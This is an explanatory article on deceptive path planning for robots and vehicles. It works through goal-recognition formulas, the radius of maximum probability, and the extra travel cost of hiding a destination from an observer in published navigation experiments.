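# What it costs a planning agent to hide its real goal

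## What is a deceptive route, and how does an observer read it?

Deceptive path planning is the problem of finding a route to a destination that keeps an observer from telling, for as long as possible, where the traveller is going. This branch of artificial intelligence combines two older ones. Path planning looks for a good route between two places on a map, and goal recognition uses a traveller's movements to estimate which of several places the traveller is trying to reach. A deceptive planner needs both, because it has to find a way across the map and predict what the observer will conclude at every point along it. The traveller, which researchers call an "agent", may be a robot, a vehicle or a character in a computer game. Misleading moves usually lengthen the journey, so hiding a goal takes extra distance, time or fuel. Much of the research concerns how much extra is needed.

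Masters and Sardina introduced the problem in *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017) with the example of a convoy escorting an important person to one of five possible destinations. An observer tracks the convoy and will send an assassin as soon as the destination is clear. The problem is to find the route that gives the observer the smallest chance of picking the right destination in time. Their definitions are still in use, and Fang, Sadler and Blum credit them with turning deceptive movement into a formal path-planning problem in *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026).

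### Routes and their cost

A path-planning problem consists of a map, a start and a goal. The map is a set of places, the connections between them, and a cost for travelling along each connection. In navigation, the cost is usually distance. A path is a chain of connected places, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its connections. The optimal cost between two places is the lowest cost of any path between them, which standard search algorithms can compute.

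The deceptive version adds a list of the goals that the observer considers possible and a goal recogniser, a program or formula that stands for the observer and gives each listed goal a probability at each step. The real goal is the place on the list where the agent will end, and the other places are decoy goals. The extra cost of a deceptive route is the cost of the route minus the optimal cost, as a percentage of the optimal cost. If a convoy drives 23 kilometres to a place that is 20 kilometres away by the shortest route, the extra cost is 15 per cent.

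### What the observer infers from movement

Older recognisers compared an agent's behaviour with a stored library of plans, which works badly for travel because there are far too many ways across a city to store. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, instead took the cost of reaching each goal in a way that fits what the observer has seen, and subtracted the cost of reaching it in a way that does not fit. The lower this difference, the more probable the goal. The method assumes that the agent is more or less efficient, so if its path so far would be a long detour on the way to A but almost direct to B, it is probably heading for B.

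For navigation Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (2017), reduced this to something much simpler. They first replaced the second cost with the plain optimal cost from the start to the goal. Then they removed the agent's history from the calculation altogether, which left:

*cost difference for a goal = optimal cost from the current place to the goal − optimal cost from the start to the goal*

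A recogniser can rank an agent's possible goals without knowing what path the agent has taken. For any goal, the total cost of the lowest-cost journey that fits the observer's sightings is the cost of travelling from the start through all the places where the agent was seen, plus the optimal cost from the current place to that goal. The first cost is the same for every goal, so it cancels out when the observer compares them. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) gives the example of a traveller who criss-crosses an airport terminal to buy a paper and get coffee. Surveillance staff who know only which door the traveller came in by and where the traveller is now can rank the boarding gates in the same order as staff who followed every step.

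The cancellation requires three conditions, which Masters and Sardina spell out. The observer must know where the agent started, she must be able to infer everything relevant about its situation from its location, and her observations must be in the order the agent visited the places. Navigation on a fixed map meets all three conditions, but other kinds of planning may not.

### The formula on a grid

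In this example, an agent moves across an open grid one square at a time, up, down, left or right, at a cost of 1 per move. It starts at (0,0). Its real goal is at (6,8), and one decoy is at (−6,8). Both are 14 moves away, and the observer initially considers them equally likely.

| Agent's place | Moves left to real goal | Moves left to decoy | Cost difference, real goal | Cost difference, decoy | Ranked first |
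|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 | tie |
| (0,4) | 10 | 10 | −4 | −4 | tie |
| (2,4) | 8 | 12 | −6 | −2 | real goal |
| (−2,4) | 12 | 8 | −2 | −6 | decoy |

At (0,4) the agent is four moves closer to both goals, so the observer has learned nothing that distinguishes them. Two squares to the right, the agent's position reveals the real goal. The same calculation for other squares shows that every square to the right of the vertical line through the start favours the real goal, every square to the left favours the decoy, and squares on the line favour neither. Anyone who knows the start and the possible goals can draw this map before the agent moves. The observer can use it to decide which squares to watch, and it is equally useful to the deceiver.

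The short formula shows which goal is most likely but is a poor guide to how confident the observer should be. Ramírez and Geffner's method turns a cost difference *d* into a probability proportional to e^(−βd) / (1 + e^(−βd)), where β sets how strongly the observer expects the agent to be efficient. With β set to 1 and the agent at (2,4), the short formula gives the real goal a probability of 53 per cent. Including the six moves the agent needed to get there changes the differences to 0 and 4 and raises the probability to 97 per cent. The goals are ranked the same way in both cases, and the definitions that follow depend only on the ranking.

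The shortcut can also change the order of the goals in one situation. If there is a third possible goal at (0,8), directly above the start, and the agent walks straight up to (0,4), the short formula gives a three-way tie. Ramírez and Geffner's original version ranks the third goal first, because the straight line is the only shortest route to it, while the other two goals each have many. When Masters and Sardina set up a case of this kind, the original version gave the goal straight ahead a probability of 0.342 and each of the others 0.329, while the short formula gave every goal a third. The gap is tiny, and the case did not come up in any of their randomly generated problems, but it could matter to a deceiver whose plan depends on an exact tie.

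### Truthful and deceptive steps

A step is truthful if, after it, the recogniser ranks the real goal strictly above every other goal. Any other step is deceptive. So (2,4) is truthful, while (0,4) and (−2,4) are deceptive. Whether a step is truthful or deceptive doesn't determine whether it lengthens the route. For example, (0,4) is deceptive but lies on a shortest route to the real goal.

The two deceptive squares mislead in different ways, which Masters and Sardina named using terms from older writing on military and diplomatic deception. Simulation, or showing the false, means that some decoy looks more likely than the real goal, as at (−2,4). Dissimulation, or hiding the real, means that the real goal looks no more likely than some other goal. Every deceptive step therefore involves dissimulation, and some also involve simulation. The tie at (0,4) involves only dissimulation. In the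 convoy story, if simulation succeeds, the assassin goes to the wrong place. If the convoy only achieves a tie, the observer does not know where to send the assassin but may still guess correctly. Not every later author counts a tie as deception.

Masters and Sardina also measured the strength of each kind at a single step. For simulation, they subtracted the real goal's probability from that of the leading decoy. For dissimulation, they used Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all the goals are equally likely. Recent papers mostly use the terms exaggeration and ambiguity. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) describes exaggeration as navigating towards a decoy, and ambiguity as staying noncommittal for as long as possible before turning to the true goal. Its formula for exaggeration gives each step a cost of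 one minus the 2017 measure of simulation. Ambiguity is narrower than dissimulation because it aims to keep the goals equally likely.

### How far the deception lasts

A whole route needs its own measure of deception. If the recogniser has no initial preference between goals, every route starts with the goals tied and ends with the agent visibly at its real goal. The last deceptive point lies between the two. It is the last place on the route where the recogniser does not yet rank the real goal as most likely, and every step after it is truthful.

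An observer may correctly identify the real goal for a time before the last deceptive point. An agent on the grid could stray to (2,4), return to the middle line and continue upwards, and for a few moves the recogniser would have identified the real goal. Masters and Sardina call such a route weakly deceptive, and a route with no truthful step before its last deceptive point strongly deceptive. The distinction would matter a good deal to the convoy, because an assassin might leave at the first clear sign, even if later moves would have contradicted it.

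The last deceptive point should come late in a planner's route, but "late" is hard to define. Here are two routes on the grid.

- The first circles about in the left half for 42 moves, reaches the middle line at (0,2), and from there heads for the real goal by a shortest route.
- The second goes straight to the decoy in 14 moves and then turns right along the top row. It crosses the middle line at (0,8), after 20 moves.

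The first route deceives the observer for more than twice as many moves as the second. But after the deception ends, the agent still has to make 12 moves that no longer hide its goal, compared with 6 on the second route. An agent with no limit on its travel could circle forever, delaying the last deceptive point as long as it liked without getting any closer to its goal.

Path completion deals with this by ignoring the distance travelled. It measures the useful progress made so far, which is the optimal cost from the start to the goal minus the optimal cost from the current place to the goal. At its last deceptive point the first route has a path completion of 14 − 12 = 2, and the second has 14 − 6 = 8. The first route deceives for longer, but the second is still deceptive closer to the goal, which is what counts for somebody trying to reach a place before an attacker does. Masters and Sardina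 point out that Keren, Gal and Karpas dealt with the same difficulty in 2015 by limiting the length of the path. Path completion allows routes to be compared without such a limit. The map determines how high path completion can be at the last deceptive point, because every step within a certain zone around the real goal is truthful.

Path completion is the cost difference with its sign reversed, so the recogniser ranks as most likely whichever goal the agent has made the most progress towards. To deceive it, an agent must keep its progress towards some decoy at least equal to its progress towards the real goal.

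Distance travelled matters again when each move uses up resources. The second route takes 26 moves, about 86 per cent more than the 14 needed, and a much shorter route could also deceive the observer as far as (0,8).

### What the observer takes for granted

Masters and Sardina assume that the observer is naive, meaning she does not expect deception, and that she believes the agent travels efficiently. They consider these simplifying assumptions reasonable when she sees the agent only once or for the first time.

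The route through the decoy shows how heavily the recogniser's result depends on the first assumption. The agent reaches the decoy at (−6,8) and continues to (−5,8) without stopping. A human observer would conclude at once that the decoy is not the goal. The recogniser still ranks the decoy far ahead, with a cost difference of −13 against −3 for the real goal, and does so until the agent crosses the middle line six moves later. A route that deceives the formula may therefore stop deceiving a person well before its official last deceptive point.

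Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, found that the standard recogniser can become more confident, rather than less, when an agent moves inefficiently. In their example, an agent sets off towards one of three goals, then walks in a loop and returns to the square it had just left, and the probability of the leading goal rises from 0.969 to 0.984. The same happens on the grid. If the agent takes ten moves to reach (2,4) instead of six, the full calculation raises the probability of the real goal from 97 to 98 per cent. Masters and Sardina proposed a corrected formula whose confidence falls as behaviour becomes more erratic, and they suggested that a sharp fall could serve as a warning of deceptive intent. The correction keeps the ranking of the goals, so it doesn't change which steps are truthful and which are deceptive.

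People may not assume that movement is efficient when they infer its goal. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* cites 2018 experiments by Berkovitz in which, in many cases, people quickly and correctly identified the goal of movements that were far from optimal, and were slower with optimal ones. These results weaken any claim that the cost-difference formula describes a human observer. Until someone has tested a route on people, it is safer to read "deceptive" in the planning literature as "deceptive to this recogniser".

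Planning a misleading route in this way also assumes that the agent knows which recogniser the observer uses. *Deceptive Path Planning: A Bayesian Game Approach* (2025) objects that earlier work typically grants the agent this knowledge. An observer who learns from repeated encounters, or who intervenes before the agent arrives, poses a harder problem than the one the convoy faces. Masters and Sardina first worked out the cost of deception for the simpler case, a fixed recogniser that treats the agent's route as honest.

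## What is the least that deception must cost?

The least extra travel needed to deceive a recogniser that treats every move as honest depends on two distances. One is how close the agent can get to its real goal before the recogniser must rank that goal first. The other is how far the agent must travel to reach that point. A planner can calculate both from the map before the agent moves.

### The radius of maximum probability

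Take a map with one decoy, and let

- *a* be the optimal cost from the start to the real goal,
- *b* be the optimal cost from the start to the decoy,
- *c* be the optimal cost between the real goal and the decoy.

Now put the agent on a shortest route between the two goals, at a distance *r* from the real goal. It is then *c* − *r* from the decoy. The recogniser's cost difference for each goal is the cost from the agent's place minus the cost from the start, which gives *r* − *a* for the real goal and (*c* − *r*) − *b* for the decoy. The recogniser ranks the goals level when the two are equal:

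*r − a = c − r − b*

*2r = c + a − b*

*r = (c + a − b) / 2*

The point at this distance from the real goal is the tipping point, *t*. On the grid from the previous section, *a* and *b* are 14 and *c* is 12, so *r* is 6 and *t* is the square (0,8). Masters and Sardina's *Deceptive Path-Planning* calls *r* the radius of maximum probability, because every step less than *r* from the real goal is truthful.

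The derivation considers only places on a shortest route between the goals, but places off that route cannot be both closer to the real goal and still deceptive. Suppose the agent is anywhere on the map at a distance *x* from the real goal, with *x* smaller than *r*. Any route from the real goal to the decoy through the agent's place has length at least *c*, so the agent is at least *c* − *x* from the decoy. The decoy's cost difference is therefore at least *c* − *x* − *b*, while the real goal's is *x* − *a*. The first exceeds the second by at least *c* + *a* − *b* − 2*x* = 2(*r* − *x*), which is positive. A lower cost difference means a higher rank, so the real goal ranks above the decoy.

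The theorem is that no route to the real goal can have its last deceptive point closer to that goal than *r*. This is true because there are no deceptive places inside that radius. It also holds for routes with loops and detours, because the recogniser's ranking depends only on where the agent is. The highest path completion that any route can have at its last deceptive point is therefore *a* − *r*, or (*a* + *b* − *c*)/2, which on the grid is 8 of the 14 moves.

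### What changes the radius

The goals' positions can make deception very easy or impossible. If the real goal lies on a shortest route to the decoy, *b* equals *a* + *c* and the radius is zero. The agent can walk straight to its goal, and the observer cannot rule out the decoy until the agent stops. If the start lies on a shortest route between the goals, *c* equals *a* + *b* and the radius is *a*, the whole distance to the real goal, so the agent cannot get closer to that goal without revealing it.

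Between these extremes, the nearer goal has the smaller radius, so an agent heading for it can get closer to its destination before the deception ends than an agent heading for the farther goal. In an example from Masters and Sardina (2019), the goals are 8 and 11 units from the start and 9 units apart, and their radii are 3 and 6. The two radii always add up to the distance between the goals, since both end at the same tipping point.

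With several decoys, each gives its own value of *r*, and the smallest one applies, because a step is deceptive as long as any decoy still matches the real goal. Adding a decoy can therefore shrink the radius but never enlarge it. Calculating the radius with five possible goals takes nine shortest-route searches, whereas fully mapping the recogniser's rankings takes one search per goal for every place on the map. An observer can also use the radius to decide how far from a building to post guards.

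On a map made of separate places, the formula gives a lower bound, because there may be no place exactly at the tipping point. If the radius is 3 kilometres and the stations on the line between the goals are 2 and 5 kilometres from the real one, the last deceptive station is 5 kilometres out. In a grid with diagonal moves that Masters and Sardina work through, the formula gives 3.53, but no square on the shortest routes between the goals is exactly that far from the real goal. The squares' distances include 3.41, 3.8 and 4.82.

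The formula also assumes that the observer initially thinks all the goals equally likely. If she favours the real goal, the radius around it grows and may even include the start, so that the agent would have to move away from its goal before it could deceive her. The formula further assumes that a journey costs the same in both directions, which isn't always true with one-way streets. Suppose a road runs 8 kilometres from the start to a fork, with a goal 2 kilometres down each branch, and a one-way system makes the drive from one goal to the other 10 kilometres. The formula gives a radius of 5 kilometres, but the observer still finds the goals equally likely at the fork, 2 kilometres from the real one.

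Under the formula, an agent inside the radius is always exposed, but an agent outside it may be exposed too. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) summarises the radius by saying that a robot can keep up its deception until it enters, which is true only if the robot enters at the right point. On the example grid, 24 squares lie exactly 6 moves from the real goal, and only (0,8) is deceptive. In Masters and Sardina's diagonal grid, an agent 10 units from one goal already seems most likely to be heading for it, while an agent 4 units away on another side seems to be heading elsewhere.

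### The price of reaching the tipping point

Once inside the radius an agent has no reason to go on deceiving and should head directly for its real goal, as *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) puts it. The cheapest route that is deceptive as far as the map allows therefore has two parts, a shortest route from the start to *t* and a shortest route from *t* to the real goal. The second part costs *r*. Compared with the optimal cost *a*, the deception adds

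*cost(start, t) + (c + a − b) / 2 − a*

A planner could also send the agent to the decoy first and then to the real goal, which adds *b* + *c* − *a*. A shortest route from the decoy to the real goal can also pass through *t*, so the agent travels much farther without staying deceptive any closer to the goal.

The worked figures from here on are calculated from the formula and are not published findings. On the grid, *t* is 8 moves from the start and 6 from the real goal. The route up the middle and then right along the top row takes 14 moves, the same as the shortest route, so the deception adds no moves. This route deceives the recogniser for as far as the 26-move route through the decoy does.

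The longer route does deceive more strongly, because the decoy looks more likely than the real goal for most of the way. But an agent can achieve this with far fewer extra moves. If it steps one square to the left at the start, walks up that column and then turns right, the decoy looks strictly more likely than the real goal until the agent gets back to the middle line. This takes 16 moves, 14 per cent more than the shortest route.

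Visiting the decoy also carries a risk that the formula doesn't include. In the Bayesian game of *Deceptive Path Planning* (2025), a defender who sees the attacker reach one goal and leave knows that the other is the real one, and puts all her remaining resources there. Such a defender would know the agent's real goal for the last 12 moves of the decoy-first route on the grid. Masters and Sardina suggested in 2017 that the more direct route through *t* might deceive a human observer for longer.

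### Why the grid makes ambiguity free

An open grid with moves in four directions always has an ambiguous route that adds no steps to the journey, wherever the start and the two goals are. The length of a journey on such a grid is the number of columns crossed plus the number of rows crossed. The route passes through the square whose column is the middle of the three places' column numbers and whose row is the middle of their row numbers. In the example, the columns are −6, 0 and 6 and the rows are 0, 8 and 8, which gives the square (0,8). The middle of three numbers lies between any two of them or equals one of them, so an agent travelling between any two of the three places can pass through this square without doubling back.

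The square therefore lies on a shortest route to the real goal, on a shortest route to the decoy, and on a shortest route between the two. The agent can reach it without lengthening its trip to either goal, and the goals stay tied along the way because each move brings the agent one step closer to both. The square is a tipping point because it also lies on a shortest route between the goals. A median graph is a network in which every three places have exactly one such meeting place. A map without loops, such as a branching cave system, is also a median graph, and its meeting place is the fork where the routes to the two goals separate.

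A planner still has to choose the right tipping point, since a grid can have several. Masters and Sardina find one by stepping back from the real goal along a shortest route to the decoy, but an open grid usually has many such routes. If the start is at (0,0), the real goal at (6,2) and the decoy at (2,6), the radius is 4, and (2,2), (4,4) and (6,6) are all deceptive squares at that radius. The route through (2,2) takes 8 steps, which is optimal. The routes through (4,4) and (6,6) take 12 and 16 steps for the same last-deceptive-point score.

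Obstacles can make full deception impossible on a shortest route. In the original example, blocking the single square (0,4) is enough. The shortest routes to both goals still take 14 moves, and the tipping point is still (0,8), but the agent now needs 10 moves to reach it instead of 8. Full deception therefore takes 16 moves, 14 per cent more than the shortest route. An agent that keeps to a shortest route must turn right at (0,3), with a path completion of 3 instead of 8. If a larger obstacle fills the five middle columns from row 1 to row 8, the agent has to go round the left side and over the top, which takes 22 moves, 57 per cent more than the shortest route.

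Letting the agent move more freely also makes this deception cost extra, because it shortens the most direct route to the real goal. Suppose the agent on the open grid can also move diagonally, at a cost of 1.41 per step. The ambiguous route still costs 14, because it goes straight up and then straight across, but the shortest route now costs 10.49, so the deception costs 33 per cent extra. If the agent can move in any direction, the shortest route costs 10 and the extra cost rises to 40 per cent. Extra cost measured on a four-way grid is therefore a poor guide to the extra cost for a vehicle on open ground.

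### The open plane

In an open plane with both goals 10 units from the start, the tipping point is halfway between the goals. The agent reaches it by walking along the midline, where every point is equally far from both goals, so the goals stay tied all the way. The agent then turns 90 degrees towards the real goal.

| Distance between goals | Radius | Best path completion | Ambiguous route | Extra cost | Decoy-first route | Extra cost |
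|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 11.80 | 18% | 14 | 40% |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 13.66 | 37% | 20 | 100% |
| 12 | 6 | 4 | 14.00 | 40% | 22 | 120% |
| 14.14 | 7.07 | 2.93 | 14.14 | 41% | 24.14 | 141% |
| 18 | 9 | 1 | 13.36 | 34% | 28 | 180% |

In this symmetric case, the ambiguous route is at most about 41 per cent longer than the direct one. Its two parts are the short sides of a right-angled triangle, and the long side is the direct line to the real goal, of length *a*. If the short sides are *p* and *r*, then *p*² + *r*² = *a*² by Pythagoras. The square of their sum is *a*² + 2*pr*, and 2*pr* is never more than *p*² + *r*², so the sum is at most √2 times *a*. It reaches that maximum when the two short sides are equal, which happens when the goals lie at right angles to each other as seen from the start.

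In the table's last row, the goals are 18 apart, in nearly opposite directions. The extra cost falls to 34 per cent because the tipping point is close to the start, so the agent has made only 1 unit of useful progress when it reveals its goal. With the goals 4 apart, half that extra cost hides the goal for 8 units out of 10. Decoys near the real goal therefore conceal more of the agent's progress for less extra cost, though an observer who has narrowed the choice to two neighbouring places may already know enough.

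The agent can leave the midline before its end and go straight to the real goal, but the observer will then identify that goal sooner. With the goals 10 apart, the options are as follows.

| Share of the midline walked | Total cost | Extra cost | Path completion when deception ends | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.36 | 4% | 1.80 | 36% |
| 50% | 10.94 | 9% | 3.39 | 68% |
| 75% | 11.94 | 19% | 4.55 | 91% |
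| 100% | 13.66 | 37% | 5.00 | 100% |

Leaving the midline halfway adds 9 per cent to the path cost and keeps about two thirds of the achievable path completion. The last quarter of the midline accounts for nearly half the total extra cost but adds only 9 per cent of the benefit. At the start, the midline points only 30 degrees away from the real goal, so most of each step is useful progress. Close to the tipping point, the goal is almost directly to the side, and a step forward brings the agent hardly any closer to it. For most purposes, the agent should therefore turn well before *t*, and a rule that always maximises the last deceptive point will add more path cost than the extra deception justifies. Fang and colleagues leave this choice to the user, whose weights on reaching the goal and on deceiving the observer can change during the journey.

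### When the real goal is nearer than the decoy

The midline works because the goals are equally far from the start. If they are not, a straight line to the tipping point may reveal the real goal. Suppose the real goal is 8 units from the start, the decoy is 12, and they are 10 apart. The radius is 3, so the agent travels 8.19 units in a straight line to *t* and 3 more to the real goal. The total is 11.19, which is 40 per cent longer than the direct path. Halfway to *t*, the agent is 4.44 from the real goal and 8.93 from the decoy. The cost differences are −3.56 and −3.07, so the recogniser ranks the real goal first.

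The tipping point is much closer to the real goal than to the decoy, so a straight line from the start to *t* points more towards the real goal. From the first step, the agent makes more progress towards the real goal than towards the decoy, and the two are equal only at *t*. Masters and Sardina expected that a direct route to the tipping point would usually be weakly deceptive, with some truthful steps along the way. Here every step between the start and *t* is truthful, so the route would fool almost nobody even though it has the best possible last deceptive point.

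The remedy lengthens the path only slightly. The points where the goals are tied form a curve from the start to the tipping point *t*. The curve is one branch of a hyperbola and bends around the nearer goal, so a straight line between any two of its points passes on that goal's side. If the agent follows the curve instead, it stays deceptive all the way and travels 8.23 units to *t* rather than 8.19, which raises the total from 11.19 to 11.23.

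An agent heading for the farther goal does not have this problem. If the two goals swap roles, the same straight line to *t* keeps the decoy ahead throughout, and the journey costs 15.19, which is 27 per cent more than the optimum of 12. But the 41 per cent ceiling does not apply when the distances are unequal. The extra cost of going straight to *t* and then on to the real goal is then at most 67 per cent, and it can approach that limit when the decoy is very far away.

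On a real map, with walls and several decoys, the tied places rarely form a neat curve. A planner can still find the shortest route that reaches a given tipping point and is deceptive at every step. It deletes the truthful places from the map and searches what remains. Masters and Sardina tested this method on maps from computer games.

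## How cheap was deception in the navigation experiments?

In 2017 Masters and Sardina planned deceptive routes for 50 problems on two computer-game maps, taken from a public benchmark collection for route-finding programs. Each problem had a start and a goal, and they added three more possible goals at random places. For every problem they computed the shortest route with A*, a standard search algorithm, and then four deceptive routes, each by a different strategy. Among the strategies that deceived the recogniser at every checkpoint, the one that added the least distance produced routes 15 per cent longer than the shortest route on average.

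### The four strategies

In the simplest strategy, the agent first visits the decoy that gives the smallest radius, then goes to the real goal. This is certain to deceive the recogniser until the agent reaches the tipping point. On the way to the decoy, each step shortens the remaining distance by the step's full length, so the agent cannot be approaching the real goal any faster. After the agent leaves the decoy, the decoy still ranks above the real goal until the tipping point.

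The direct strategy takes the two-part route through the tipping point, and this route may be truthful for some or all of the way to that point.

The biased strategy is meant to correct this by changing how A* searches. A* extends the route with the smallest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. Masters and Sardina multiplied the estimate by a constant greater than 1 at every place that seemed nearer to the real goal than to the decoy. The search then explores those places later, so the route tends to pass on the decoy's side where there is a choice.

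The pruned strategy searches for a route that avoids every truthful place on the way to the tipping point. Such a route always exists, because the one via the decoy passes through no truthful places before the tipping point.

To check the results, Masters and Sardina cut each route off at the radius of maximum probability and ran Ramírez and Geffner's original recogniser at six checkpoints along the remaining part. The last six columns of the table show the percentage of the 50 routes that were deceptive at each checkpoint. The extra costs can be calculated from the average costs.

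| Strategy | Average cost | Extra cost | 10% of the way | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route (A*) | 215.9 | – | 78 | 68 | 40 | 32 | 22 | 12 |
| Via the decoy | 375.2 | 74% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Direct to the tipping point | 245.2 | 14% | 92 | 88 | 76 | 72 | 62 | 74 |
| Direct, with biased search | 245.6 | 14% | 90 | 90 | 72 | 66 | 68 | 70 |
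| Truthful places pruned | 248.7 | 15% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

### What the extra distance bought

Like the routes via the decoy, the pruned routes deceived the recogniser at every checkpoint, but they added only about a fifth as much extra distance. They were only 3.5 units longer than the direct routes. Nearly all of the 15 per cent increase therefore comes from the detour to the tipping point, and staying deceptive throughout that detour adds less than 2 percentage points. Similarly, on the open plane, following the curve of tied places instead of a straight line hardly lengthened the journey.

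The direct routes were much less reliable. The share of deceptive routes rose from 62 to 74 per cent between the last two checkpoints, so at least six routes must have switched from truthful back to deceptive just before the radius. An observer who acted at the first clear sign would already have known where those agents were going. Another 13 routes were truthful at the last checkpoint, almost at the tipping point.

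Biasing the search didn't make the routes more deceptive. Averaged over the six checkpoints, 77 per cent of the direct routes were deceptive and 76 per cent of the biased ones. This is probably because the rule compares the agent's distances to the two goals, while the recogniser compares the agent's progress towards them. If the real goal is 8 units from the start and the decoy is 12, every place where the recogniser ranks them equally is 4 units nearer to the real goal. The rule gives those places the same penalty as truthful ones, so it doesn't steer the search towards them.

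At the first checkpoint, 78 per cent of the shortest routes were already deceptive, presumably because the shortest routes to several goals often start in the same direction. The pruned strategy raised that share by only 22 percentage points there, but by 60 points halfway to the radius and 88 at the last checkpoint. An agent that needs to hide its goal only for the first part of a journey can therefore often take a shortest route, and the extra distance of a deceptive route mainly helps to hide the goal later on.

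The pruned search took by far the most computing time, about 700 times as much as the direct strategy and nearly 7,000 times as much as plain A*, because it recalculated the recogniser's ranking at each place it considered. Masters and Sardina proposed calculating the rankings for the whole map beforehand, so that the search could just look them up. They expected this to close the gap, but they timed only the slow version. Their proposal is plausible because, where distances are the same in both directions, a single sweep outwards from each goal gives its distance from every place on the map. A planner can reuse those distances when the agent starts from somewhere else.

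### What the 15 per cent leaves out

The 15 per cent compares two averages, and Masters and Sardina published no spread around them, so a planner can't infer the extra distance for a single trip from it. The figure would be the same if every deceptive route were 15 per cent longer than the shortest one, or if half were no longer and the other half were 30 per cent longer. The earlier grid example shows how large the differences can be, since one wide obstacle raised the extra distance for full deception from zero to 57 per cent. Comparing averages also gives long journeys more weight than short ones.

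The length of the detour also depends on where the goals are. Three random decoys give a planner three chances of a convenient tipping point, a choice it doesn't have when the only plausible decoy lies in the opposite direction from the real goal.

The perfect scores at the checkpoints were almost guaranteed, because the planner removed every place where its recogniser would have ranked the real goal first, and the test used a recogniser that gives almost the same rankings. A failure on any pruned route would have meant a fault in the program or one of the rare cases in which the two formulas disagree. The experiment measured how much extra travel it takes to mislead this recogniser. The 2017 results do not show whether a different observer would also be misled.

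A tie between the real goal and a decoy at a checkpoint also counts as deception. A pruned route may keep the two level for long stretches, whereas a route via the decoy puts the decoy well ahead for most of the way. The two strategies score the same in the table, but some of the difference between 15 and 74 per cent may reflect stronger deception. Masters and Sardina left the strength of deception at each step to future work. A person might see through a route that passes the decoy without stopping, but people in the *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) experiment found such routes significantly more misleading than the shortest ones.

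A larger omission is the last part of the journey. Every checkpoint lies outside the radius of maximum probability, and inside that radius the agent's movements reveal its goal. In the open-plane example with the goals 10 units apart, this last part makes up 5 of the route's 13.66 units, or 37 per cent. With the goals 18 units apart, it makes up 67 per cent. A route can thus score 100 per cent at every checkpoint and still reveal its goal for most of its length. Masters and Sardina did not report the average radius, so their figures do not show what share of a whole journey was deceptive.

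### A vehicle with a turning circle and a neural observer

The 2017 experiment moved an agent between discrete locations on a map. But a car or an aircraft cannot turn on the spot, and its observer may rely on a trained neural network rather than a cost formula. In *Adversarial Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, Nichols, Jimenez and colleagues (2022) built a planner for these conditions called Adversarial RRT*. They tested it in simulation on a vehicle that always drives forwards at 1 metre per second and has a minimum turning radius of 1 metre.

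The planner extends one called RRT*, which grows a tree of possible routes out from the start. In each round, it picks a random point and joins it to the tree by the lowest-cost path it can find that avoids obstacles. It then reroutes nearby branches through the new point wherever that lowers their cost. After a set number of rounds, it returns the lowest-cost branch that reaches the goal.

In ordinary RRT* the cost of a branch is its length. Nichols and colleagues subtracted a reward for deception, so that each metre costs

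*1 − α × D*

where *D* is a deception score and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much deception counts. With α at 0 the planner simply looks for a short route. They tried two scores, much like the 2017 measures for a single step. The simulation score is the leading decoy's lead in probability over the real goal, and the entropy score is the observer's uncertainty.

If α is 0.6 and the planner uses the simulation score, it gives a weight of 0.58 to a metre on which the leading decoy has a probability of 0.8 and the real goal 0.1. If those probabilities are reversed, the weight is 1.42. The planner will therefore travel up to about 2.4 misleading metres to avoid one revealing metre.

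The probabilities come from a neural network in the planner that stands in for the observer. The network's output at each point on a route depends on everything before it, so rerouting one branch changes the scores of everything farther along, and the planner has to recalculate them. For the same reason, the planner, unlike RRT*, isn't guaranteed to approach the lowest-cost route as it samples more points. It may miss a shorter route that is equally deceptive.

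For the test, Nichols and colleagues trained a second network as the observer. They trained each network on its own set of 40,000 nearly shortest routes to five possible goals on a fixed map. Accuracy was the share of the journey during which the observer network ranked the real goal first, averaged over 1,500 routes on three maps for each setting. It was 46 per cent on ordinary RRT* routes. With the simulation score, it fell to 10 per cent on routes at most 16 per cent longer than optimal. With the entropy score, it fell to about 17 per cent.

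With five possible goals, a random guess is right 20 per cent of the time. An observer would have done better to guess at random than to rely on this network, because the planner had steered the vehicle so that the network usually ranked a wrong goal first. The entropy score is designed only to make the goals look equally likely, which is consistent with an accuracy close to chance.

This 16 per cent and the 15 per cent from 2017 measure different things, so their closeness does not confirm the earlier result. The 15 per cent is the extra path cost the pruned routes needed to meet a fixed standard, while the 16 per cent is the extra path cost at the best of several settings of α for Adversarial RRT*, whose routes had no standard to meet. The 2022 accuracy, however, covers the entire journey, including the approach to the goal that the 2017 checkpoints left out. Even on that approach, the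 network did not settle on the right answer when the planner used the simulation score. Unlike a recogniser that compares path costs, a trained network does not have to rank the real goal first once the agent is close enough.

### How much of the fall was deception?

Some of the observer network's errors probably had little to do with deceptive planning. Nichols and colleagues also tested plain RRT, an older planner that does not shorten its routes and has no deception score. Its routes were 40 per cent longer than optimal, and they too made the network much less accurate. The network had been trained only on nearly shortest routes, so an unfamiliar shape may be enough to cause errors. Adversarial RRT* still misled the network more, with far less extra distance, which shows that its deception score contributed. But a network also trained on roundabout routes might have been harder to mislead.

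The planner's own network also closely matched the observer. The two learned from different routes, so the planner did not have the exact network it had to deceive, but their design was identical and both sets of training routes came from the same planner on the same map. Nichols (2022), in *Leveraging Adversarial Machine Learning Techniques for Deceptive Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, calls the observer naive and leaves open whether the method could fool one that expects deception. He thinks this would probably depend on how well the planner's network reproduces the observer's assumptions. Such an observer would also be difficult to train, because it would need examples of many kinds of deceptive behaviour.

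A simulated race combined the benefit of deception and the delay from detours in a single measure. The vehicle had to deliver a package to one of the five goals before a pirate got there. The pirate had an identical vehicle, started near the middle of the goals, and headed for whichever goal the observer network currently ranked first. Both vehicles moved at the same speed, so every metre of detour gave the pirate another second to reach the goal.

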